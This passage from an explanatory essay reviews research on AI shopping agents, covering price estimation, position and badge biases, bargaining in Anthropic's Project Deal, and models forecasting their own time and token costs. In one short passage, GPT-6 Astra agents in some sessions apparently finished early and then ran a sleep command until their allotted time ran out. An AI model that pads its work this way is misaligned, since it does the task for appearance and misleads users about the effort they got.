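All four models priced the necklace 1.9 to 3.3 times as high in the formal photograph as when it lay flat. The rest of the pattern differed by model. GPT-5.6 gave its highest price for the party photograph. Kimi gave a lower price for the recycling yard photograph than for the one with no person, and Grok's prices seemed to depend more on whether a person was present than on the clothes. A fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to give a price for most of the photographs.

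Every estimate in the table is many times the $2.43 on the receipt, but most of that gap has nothing to do with clothes. Kimi's formal price was 43 times the receipt, which breaks down into

(flat price / receipt) × (formal price / flat price) = 18.7 × 2.3

The first factor is the baseline, which is the price a model estimates from the flat photograph. A high baseline is not clearly a mistake, because a photograph can't show that a necklace came from a very cheap online shop. Lee considers $15 to $40 a plausible retail price for such a necklace. Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok stayed in that range in every session with the flat photograph, while Kimi did so in only 10% of them. The second factor is the effect of the context, as those three models gave sensible prices until a person wore the necklace.

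The effect persisted when Lee replaced the photographs with written descriptions. All six models she tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro, priced the formal version at 2.2 to 3.9 times the recycling-yard version. The descriptions also differed slightly in jewellery, with drop earrings in one and hoops in the other, so clothes and setting may not account for the whole difference. Still, cropping the person out of a photograph would not protect a buyer from an estimate inflated by the seller's description.

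Telling the models to ignore clothing and setting had little effect. The ratio between the prices for the formal and yard photographs fell from 3.3 to 2.6 for Claude and did not change reliably for the other models. Showing both photographs in one conversation reduced the ratio more, to about 1.5 for Claude and 1.1 for GPT-5.6. The first estimate may have anchored the second. The models apparently did not always recognise the necklace, since Claude never said in 24 sessions that the two photographs showed the same one.

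A model can reasonably give the setting some weight when it estimates a price. Plated brass and solid gold can look the same in a photograph, and a person in a tailored blazer is probably more likely to be wearing gold. In the written version the model can't see the necklace, so it has even more reason to use the setting as a clue. But the seller often chooses the setting, so a model helping a buyer should give little weight to clues that a seller can create for free.

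The study used one necklace, one wearer and four photographs that differed in lighting, pose and background as well as clothes. Lee did not preregister her comparisons, and with about ten sessions per photograph, only large effects are clear. No people priced the necklace, and they might have done no better, since people are also prone to this "halo effect", in which a general impression affects judgements of unrelated qualities.

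The other studies don't settle how models compare with people either. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, come closest for recent models, but they asked people which art prints they preferred, not what the prints would cost. The 1,596 prints had sold for €10 to €395. Where two prints had different prices, at least two of the three judges preferred the more expensive one only 35% of the time. The judges saw every set arranged from cheapest to most expensive, so they may have favoured the cheaper prints because they came first, not because they looked better. On the pairs where people preferred the more expensive print, GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked it higher 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Appearance seems to be a weak guide to the price of such prints, so a model that judges them by their looks is unlikely to price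 them well.

### When learned prices go out of date

Prices keep changing after a model's training ends. If a phone loses 3% of its value each month, an estimate that was exact when training ended will be 20% too high six months later. Some changes are more sudden. Wang and colleagues mention that the iPhone 16 lost value quickly once the iPhone 17 came out. A shortage of memory chips raises the price of used phones, because new ones become more expensive and used ones more attractive. A model that has learned only that phones get cheaper with age would then predict a fall in price instead of a rise.

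The Beijing houses show how an outdated price level affects estimates. Prices there changed a lot over the three years of the data. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 41%, and the errors varied so little from house to house that most were probably in the same direction. The model may have ranked the houses reasonably well while pricing nearly all of them at the wrong level. The ten comparable houses in its prompt did not prevent this, because Geerts and colleagues had chosen them by location or similarity, not by how recently they had sold. A short monthly report on the city's market reduced Llama 3.1 70B's error from 40% to 33%. LightGBM, which could learn the trend from the dates of thousands of sales, had an error of 11%.

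Looking up prices therefore helps only to the extent that the prices are recent. If a phone's price falls from $800 to $600 overnight, then a month later two thirds of a 90-day window still dates from before the fall. If listings arrive at a steady rate, their average price is $733, which is 22% too high. A model could give more weight to the newest listings if it knew which they were, but Wang and colleagues' sample prompt gives a description and a price for each listing, without a date. A shorter window would solve this for phones, but it might leave no listings to compare for a rare bicycle.

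Retrieval also can't supply information that the listings leave out. A product that nobody has sold yet has no comparable prices, and if a listing doesn't mention that a bicycle has a cracked frame, the model will compare the bicycle with sound ones. Asking prices are also biased upward, because a fairly priced bicycle sells quickly and its listing disappears, while an overpriced one may stay up for months. A buyer's agent that searches listings will therefore estimate too high a price, even if every listing is current. It can avoid this bias by using records of completed sales, where a marketplace publishes them.

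## Choosing and bargaining for a buyer

An agent could know the fair price of every bicycle in town and still buy the wrong one. It also has to judge how good each bicycle is, find out what this family needs, and decide how much extra a better bicycle is worth to them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study of a simulated market at Microsoft, score each purchase with a simple formula:

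utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any.

Suppose a bicycle of the right size is worth $150 to the family and one of the wrong size is worth nothing. A 20-inch bicycle costs $80, a 16-inch one costs $60, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the girl needs the larger size. If it buys the 20-inch bicycle without asking, the expected utility is 0.6 × 150 − 80, or $10. If it first asks how tall she is and buys the size that fits, the expected utility is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90, or $78. Asking is therefore worth $68, far more than an agent is likely to save by haggling over an $80 bicycle.

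Real goods also differ in degree. One bicycle may have smoother gears for $20 more, and whether they are worth the extra money depends on the buyer.

### Reading prices and using them

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price, as the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in the price. If a shop raises the price of a juice by 5%, from $4.00 to $4.20, and weekly sales fall by 13%, from 100 to 87, the elasticity is −13 / 5, or −2.6. This is about the average for human shoppers choosing between brands, which was −2.62 in a review of 1,851 published estimates.

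*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) measured elasticity for models that choose from pictures of supermarket shelves. Each shelf held 12 products from one category, such as soft drinks, labelled A to L. The price tags showed 80%, 100% or 125% of the list price, chosen at random. The model answered with the letter of the product it would put in the basket, without reasoning first. Every product appeared in many positions and with different letters, so the researchers could separate a preference for the product from a preference for its position or label.

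| Model | Finds the product with a given price | Elasticity, no budget mentioned | Elasticity, "on a tight budget" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | +0.36 | −5.64 |

The models could read nearly every price, but they ignored prices when the prompt only asked them to shop for a soft drink. None of the elasticities in that column is reliably different from zero. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, two of the models came close to the human average and the third responded to price about twice as strongly. The figure for Claude is less certain because Claude gave a valid answer on only 66% of the shelves with the budget prompt.

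People care about prices without being reminded because they are spending their own money, but the first prompt gave the models no reason to save any. Many buyers would leave out the same instruction, since few parents think to say they would rather pay less. The human average also isn't the right target for every buyer, since a family short of money may well want an agent that responds to prices more strongly than −2.6.

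Another test put two identical packs side by side, one at 80% of the list price and the other at 125%, so the second cost 56% more. Qwen3.8-Flash, shopping on a tight budget, chose the cheaper pack in only 58.7% of the cases where it chose either. Kim and colleagues give no figure for the other two models. They count this result as a response to price because it is above 50%, but a person who had noticed the prices would take the cheaper pack almost every time.

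It is also a weaker response than the model's own elasticity implies. In the researchers' statistical model of choice, an elasticity of −2.28 on a shelf of 12 products corresponds to odds of

(1.25 / 0.80)^2.49 ≈ 3

to 1 in favour of the cheaper pack, or about 75%. Qwen could find a given price on every shelf when someone asked for it, but it didn't consistently compare the two prices when deciding what to buy. The probing experiments found a similar gap inside networks, between holding information and using it.

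### What the buyer has not said

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of 22 shopping agents, which Roberts (2026) described for Fortune in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. The agents had to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and they succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, one built on Google's Gemini and one from Meta, reached 82%. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%.

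Each shopper, played by another AI agent, had a list of requirements. For the television, these included a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console. The shopper volunteered only some of them, so the buying agent had to ask about the rest within a reasonable time. It failed if it bought something that did not meet the shopper's needs or found nothing suitable to suggest. An agent with perfect knowledge of television prices would still have failed if it never asked about the console. The design suggests that ignorance of prices was not the main problem, although Roberts doesn't give a breakdown of the failures.

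Fortune reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but the published success rates fit 15 trips for each of the three products, since 37 successes out of 45 is 82% and no whole number out of 15 gives that rate. If so, only three trips separate the two best agents from the one in third place, and the exact ranking means little. The link between running cost and success is more convincing, as the five agents that cost the most to run succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the five cheapest.

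Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building payment tools for shopping agents and will profit if people use them. Its head of growth told Fortune that consumers would soon be able to trust these agents and delegate to them. A 57% success rate does little to support that claim, but Fortune reports no comparison with human shop assistants, who also sell people the wrong products. Real shoppers may be easier to question than Visa's simulated ones, or harder, since they often don't know what they want.

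A test that scores only the final purchase can't show which requirement the agent missed. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) addresses this with 662 tasks based on real Amazon products and reviews. Each shopper's requirements are split among the request, a stored profile that the agent can look up, and answers the shopper gives only when asked. The source of a missed requirement shows what the agent needs to do better, such as checking the profile or asking the shopper more questions.

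Records of past purchases can replace some of those questions. Also in their study, Kim and colleagues gave models the past purchases of American households and had them plan shopping trips. On average, a product category in a model's basket turned up in 29% of the household's real trips in the following months. Repeating one of the household's old trips did equally well, and drawing categories at random, weighted by how often the household bought them, did slightly better, at 31%, so the models added little to a good record. They helped more when given only a description of the household, such as low income with children. Their baskets then reflected the real differences between groups about twice as well as those of a statistical method trained on 383 households, but the correlation was still only about 0.28, so general knowledge about families is a weak guide to what a particular family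 wants.

### Ratings, badges and places on the page

An agent can't inspect most goods sold online, so it has to judge their quality from the listing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a listing affect an agent's choice. Agents bought one product from a page in a mock store, where the researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. Nothing else about the products changed, so any shift in the agents' choices had to come from these features.

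The results are easiest to compare as prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.060 to a product's score in the fitted model of choice, and each unit of the natural logarithm of price subtracted 1.623. A seller with the badge could therefore charge

e^(1.060 / 1.623) − 1 ≈ 92%

more and keep the same chance of a sale. The other increases in the table have the same meaning.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
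|---|---|---|---|
| Second row to first row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. Their price elasticities, between −1.6 and −2.2, were similar to those of people. But some of the weights they gave to these attributes are hard to defend. GPT-4.1 would pay two thirds more for a product rated 0.1 stars higher. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by one star, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about that much by chance.

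The position effects are even harder to justify, because the researchers assigned positions at random. In a real store, a high position may be some evidence of quality, but it may also reflect what the seller paid for it. The models were less likely to choose products openly marked as advertising. A "Sponsored" tag cut the chance of choosing a product from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, which persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. When also told to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge.

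Sellers can exploit such tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in one case it raised the product's share of purchases by almost 24 percentage points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence from a seller is worth. They offered agents two closely matched products, added a phrase to one, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. In six conditions, agents chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the effects looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from about $2 to $32 on a pair of $150 headphones.

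A claim that 100,000 customers bought a product may be informative, if it is true. But one of the larger effects in this study came from saying that nine out of ten buyers keep one product and that one in ten returns its rival, although the two statements mean the same thing. Like the blazer in the necklace photographs, this wording costs the seller nothing. Most of the models in the study are old, and the main one is GPT-4o.

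### Whether newer models still have these habits

The three recent models in *Seeing Like a Shopper* still favoured certain positions and labels. Labelling a product "A" multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by between 2.3 and 8.8. For GPT-6 Luna, which showed the largest effect, the label raises a product's chance of being chosen from one in 12 to about 44%. The letter itself was responsible, because the first letter had a much smaller effect when the labels ran from M to X.

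The models also preferred the top shelf, which multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.9 to 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people choosing from photographs. When Kim and colleagues turned the pictures upside down, Claude and Qwen preferred the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image.

These preferences mattered much less when the task was specific. The models chose the one suitable product on 90% to 96% of shelves when asked for something to check for a fever or a container to carry water to potted plants. So the preferences should affect the choice less when a parent asks for a 20-inch bicycle with working brakes than when a parent asks for a nice bicycle.

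More reasoning also seems to reduce the effect of a listing's position. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five language models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions and varied how much the models reasoned. The models searched more widely than people did, and position affected their final choice mainly when they reasoned less. This fits the shelf results, since Kim's models answered without reasoning first. An agent built on a current model and given time to reason is probably less influenced by position than the agents of 2025 were, but one that runs on a cheap, fast setting may not be.

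### The first offer

Sellers of used bicycles usually reply one at a time instead of listing fixed prices on one page, so the buyer has to decide when to stop waiting. *Magentic Marketplace* simulates this with agents for both buyers and sellers. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a Mexican restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches for businesses, questions their agents, and pays for one of the offers they make.

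GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three businesses that best matched each request. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models didn't contact many more businesses when they had more to choose from.

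Bansal and colleagues suspect this is partly because agents take early offers. Agents chose the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. With a longer list, an agent is more likely to contact unsuitable businesses, and one of those may reply first.

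An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if all the offers are equally good, and the businesses in a companion test of search positions were identical. But an agent that pays at once can't find out whether a better offer was coming. If three sellers of similar bicycles each ask a price anywhere between $60 and $100, with all prices equally likely, the first will ask $80 on average and the cheapest of the three will ask $70. An agent that always takes the first offer will therefore pay $10 more on average than one that waits for all three and picks the cheapest.

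No published study seems to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026. The agent's operator could avoid the problem with a simple software rule that blocks payment until three offers have arrived or a deadline has passed.

### Bargaining for an owner

Bargaining determines how two people divide the gain from a trade. If an old bicycle is worth $35 to its owner and $80 to a buyer, any price in between leaves both better off, and the price they agree on determines how much of the $45 gain each of them gets.

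In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. A model first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The models then posted listings, haggled and closed deals over the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

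A seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average for the same item than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a stronger agent was worth about 12% to 13% of the price. In the most striking case, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and the same buyer.

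Opus could make mistakes when negotiating. In one all-Opus run, the agent looking for a bicycle said in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend, which most human buyers would keep to themselves. It still talked the seller of a folding bicycle down from $75 to $65.

These estimates come from 782 deals and are statistically significant, but they don't isolate skill at haggling. The agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have done better partly by finding keener buyers and cheaper sellers. The traders were also colleagues selling small things to one another, which is gentler than bargaining with a professional dealer or wholesale supplier. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for.

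The advantage also depends on which model the other side uses. If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by about $0.23.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both parties, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. This isn't very surprising, because an owner who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't find out that someone would have paid $65.

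Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had apparently understood his taste very well, but his interview, which took less than ten minutes, had not covered what he already had.

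### What would have prevented each mistake

The mistake with the second snowboard came from missing information about the buyer, since one question would have prevented it. Most of the failures in Visa's test probably had the same cause. The models that ignored shelf prices also belong in this group, although their behaviour looks more like a poor default, because a few words about a tight budget were enough to change it.

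The effect of position is different because it persisted even when agents were told to ignore position, which makes it a habit of choice. The choice between the two identical packs also reflects a habit, since the model had access to the budget and both prices. Accepting the first offer is probably a habit too, though an explicit instruction to wait might stop it.

Missing knowledge of prices or products caused few of these failures, largely because the researchers supplied the relevant facts or made them available on request. *Magentic Marketplace* is a partial exception, since its agents did much better when they didn't have to find suitable businesses themselves. Missing knowledge would matter more for a used bicycle, which has no star rating and may have worn brakes that the listing doesn't mention. Opus and Haiku worked from the same interviews in the same market, so the gap between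 them must come from how well they searched and bargained.

A buyer can check whether the order of listings affects the agent's choice by rearranging them and seeing whether it picks a different bicycle. Kim and colleagues used 12 arrangements of each shelf, then subtracted the estimated effects of letter and position. When they simply counted Claude Haiku 5.5's 12 answers, the resulting product ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the preferences the model showed across all the other pictures. Subtracting the effects raised the correlation to 0.54. This correction recovers the model's own preferences, so buyers still have to tell the agent theirs.

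## Estimating the cost of the model's own work

A language model's training text includes many statements about how long people take to do things, in sources such as recipes, timesheets and forum posts. It contains very little about how long the model itself takes, because the model did not exist when people wrote the text and its provider chooses the hardware afterwards. Asking a model to estimate how long its own work will take is therefore a good test of grounding, since the model has little text to copy from and a good estimate has to come from some connection to what it does.

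For an agent on the bicycle errand, its own share of the cost is mostly time and tokens. The two are related:

time ≈ tokens written / tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

The time a model takes on a task depends on how many tokens it generates and how fast the hardware generates them. A model with a good representation of its own behaviour could estimate the number of tokens, but the prompt doesn't indicate which chip is in use. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. A bad time estimate could therefore mean that the model lacks a useful representation of its own work, or only that the prompt didn't give its speed.

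### Minutes for work that takes seconds

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, from a "hello world" program to an essay, and then measured how long they took.

| Model | Median of estimate / true time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 (not significant) |

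The two small open models guessed too low, but their medians are closer to 1 than GPT-5's. This means only that their guesses were roughly the right size overall. The guesses did not correlate with how long the tasks took, so the models could not tell a quick task from a slow one.

The models were almost always right about which of two random tasks would take longer, since one often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore chose 26 pairs that were harder to compare, including 11 in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner. GPT-5 got only 2 of those 11 right, which suggests that it was judging time by difficulty. The evidence for this is thin. Someone guessing at random would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time. But the other three models got 5 or 6 right, and if all four were guessing independently, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about 12%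 of the time. Some of the pairs were also nearly tied, such as one with times of 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8 when it was set to reason harder. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the answers taking longer, which moved the true times closer to the estimates.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested much newer models on 222 longer tasks, including programming, web research and editing slides. Each model forecast how many minutes each task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. In other sessions, the researchers told the model how long to work. The last two columns give the typical factor by which the model missed, in either direction.

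| Model | Median time taken | Median forecast | Error of forecast | Error when told how long to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 min | 15 min | 2.6× | 2.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 min | 15 min | 2.9× | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 min | 15 min | 3.8× | 1.8× |

Most forecasts were too high, but they rose roughly in proportion to the time the tasks took. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time on average, so a user could remove much of the bias by dividing them by three, though individual forecasts would still be inaccurate.

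Forecasts can also look accurate on average by accident. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild. Opus took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, so similar forecasts made Opus look well calibrated and GPT-5.5 wrong by a factor of four.

### How long people take

If models learn from text, they should be better at estimating people's time than the cost of their own work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is impressive, since Claude saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code. The correlation between the logarithms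 of the times, which also reflects how far apart the times are, showed a wider gap, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Giving it ten example tasks with their true times did not clearly improve its estimates.

In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read records of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, with a log correlation of 0.83. However, there were only 34 comparisons, and the people were also guessing.

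Claude's estimates of people's time were somewhat high overall, while GPT-5's estimates of its own time were typically six times too high. The correlations don't show the same advantage for estimating people's time. GPT-5's log correlation for its own time was 0.65 in Garikaparthi's study, higher than Claude's 0.46 for developers' time. But the tasks in that study ranged from trivial programs to very hard ones, and a high correlation is easier to achieve on such a range than on a list of ordinary software tasks.

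Even that difference seems to have shrunk. Models' forecasts of their own work were off by 2.6 to 3.8 times, which is not much worse than the errors METR found for people's work, though the tasks differ. Recent models also give separate estimates for themselves and for people. In another of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early trials, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a programming-language tool, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a person. The models may have learned this from timestamped records of AI agents at work, but the study did not test that.

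### What a clock changes

Asking a language model how long finished work took better shows whether it lacks information or lacks a world model, because the work is already in the record. Garikaparthi's models, which had no clock, also estimated these times badly. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three newer models about 23 finished tasks. The models' answers were almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time, and close without the tool because the session logs contained timestamps. Without any time cues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and those of the other two models reached about 2.6.

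The models could therefore use a clock reading, but without one they had only a rough sense of how long the work had taken. The version without time cues also left out the models' hidden reasoning, and with it the record of how much thinking they had done, which may explain part of the increase in error. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Without those questions, the typical errors were only 1.4 to 2.0.

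A clock can help a model stop on time, though it can't show how long a future task will take. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of how long its work would take were off by a factor of 2.9, but when it was told how long to work, it came within a factor of 1.2 of that time. Fable 5.1 could also check the time, but it missed the time it was told to work by a factor of 2.9. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. In one case, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after fifteen.

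An agent can also keep to the time it is given without using it well. In 14 of 158 classifiable Astra sessions, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. A parent who tells an agent to search for an hour may therefore get ten minutes of searching and a wait. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the longest sessions scored no better or worse than the shortest ones.

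### Forecasting the token bill

Forecasting token use is a better test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour than forecasting time, because the token count doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 real software bugs. The models could inspect the code before answering, and the prompt included a worked example. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of the tokens it would write. All eight models predicted too few tokens.

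The models were especially bad at estimating input, the tokens a model reads. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call normally includes the whole history so far. If an agent opens a listing page of 2,000 tokens and then makes 30 more calls, rereading that page adds 60,000 input tokens. Providers charge much less for text the model has recently read, but rereading was still the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill.

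Human judgements of difficulty are not a good substitute for the models' forecasts. Agents used more tokens on almost 7% of the bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes than on the average bug rated at over an hour. A useful forecast also has to be about the particular model rather than AI agents in general, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5 did on the same bugs.

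Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. When the same model fixed the same bug four times, the highest token count was typically twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. But the correlations were modest even after Bai and colleagues averaged token use over the four attempts, which should have removed some of this noise.

Forecasting also uses tokens. For GPT-5.2, the forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a third as much. For two older Claude models, it cost more than twice as much as the task, so a $1 task would have cost over $3 with a forecast. In such cases it is better to start the task without one.

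Hidden states contain some information about how much a model is about to write. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict answer length from the hidden states of small open models at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, against 59 for always guessing the median length. The length varied by about 35 tokens when the model answered the same problem repeatedly, so the probe was not far from the best possible forecast. A simple model given only the wording and length of the question achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median, so about half of that improvement could have come from those features.

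Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. Merzouk and colleagues did not try random directions for comparison, and they point out that the test doesn't show that the model normally uses this estimate. The test also covers only single answers. The length of an errand depends on sellers' replies, which no hidden state contains at the start.

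Recent models mostly overestimate how long their work will take, but the models in Bai's study underestimated how many tokens they would use. If a model made both errors on the same task, its forecasts would imply that it writes far more slowly than it does. This suggests, though only tentatively because the two studies used different models and tasks, that models estimate time and tokens separately rather than from one representation of the work.

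### Revising the forecast as work proceeds

A person who has contacted twelve sellers without finding a 20-inch bicycle will start to expect a long search, and may give up. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents revise their expectations in this way. They recorded five models working on a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. Then they replayed each recording and, after every step, asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or report that it could not finish within the budget.

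In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. At best, a model's ranges contained the true cost half of the time. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth. In the warehouse setting, the models predicted storage use better than a simple extrapolation of past use did, but for money the extrapolation was often about as good.

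Late warnings were still useful. If the agent had stopped the first time it answered "impossible", it would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used on failed attempts, and its success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A spending limit set by the user would also end a hopeless search, but only after the agent had spent the full amount.

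*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful comparison because it forecasts an agent's token use without asking the agent. It uses small statistical models trained on logs of earlier work. As the agent proceeds, the system updates the forecast using signs such as the length of the last input and the number of calls without progress. It also accounts for repeated reading. If one stage adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow, those calls read an extra n × g tokens in total, as with the listing page.

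For GPT-5.4 fixing software bugs, the average errors in tokens were:

| Forecast | Before starting | While working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Some of the improvement is automatic, since less work remains to forecast. But TokenCast improved much more. Across six models and four kinds of task, its error was on average 2% higher than the best rival method's before work began and 28% lower once the agent had completed some calls. Thousands of logs gave TokenCast little advantage at the start, which suggests that much of the early uncertainty comes from the task and from chance. Missing information is therefore the better explanation for the agent's early errors. Later, the record contained signs of a long job, but the agent used them poorly, which points to a weak model of its own work.

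TokenCast's ranges were also better calibrated than the agents' own. The ranges it gave before work started were meant to contain the true total 90% of the time. They did so 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agents' ranges. But they were about 750,000 tokens wide, twice as wide as the agents', which limits their use for quoting a price in advance. Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded work and used the forecasts to decide when to stop. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and the same share of attempts reached their recorded end, but the researchers did not check how many of those had fixed the bug.

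This kind of forecast needs logs of similar tasks. On an unfamiliar task, TokenCast's forecasts during the work had 47% higher error than the agent's own. After training on 20 examples of the new task, TokenCast's error was 15% lower than the agent's. An agent that has never shopped for second-hand goods could therefore start with poor forecasts and get useful ones after a modest number of errands, if they are logged.

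Training the language model itself has had mixed results. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to forecast costs in the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy in predicting whether an attempt would succeed within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Since 25.5% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. The model's ranges for the remaining cost were less reliable, containing the true figure only 47% of the time after training, up from 10.5%. Models trained on the puzzle and tested on the research questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their score, less than would be expected if they had learned something general about how they work.

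## Weighing the cost of being wrong

An accurate forecast of cost isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose a parent finds a bicycle whose brakes feel slightly soft, and knows that finding another would take one more evening. Whether to keep looking depends on how likely the brakes are to be faulty, and on how bad it would be to accept a faulty bicycle or reject a sound one.

### The decision threshold

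Walking away from a sound bicycle is a false alarm, and buying a faulty one is a miss. If p is the probability of a fault, walking away has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and buying has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Walking away is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

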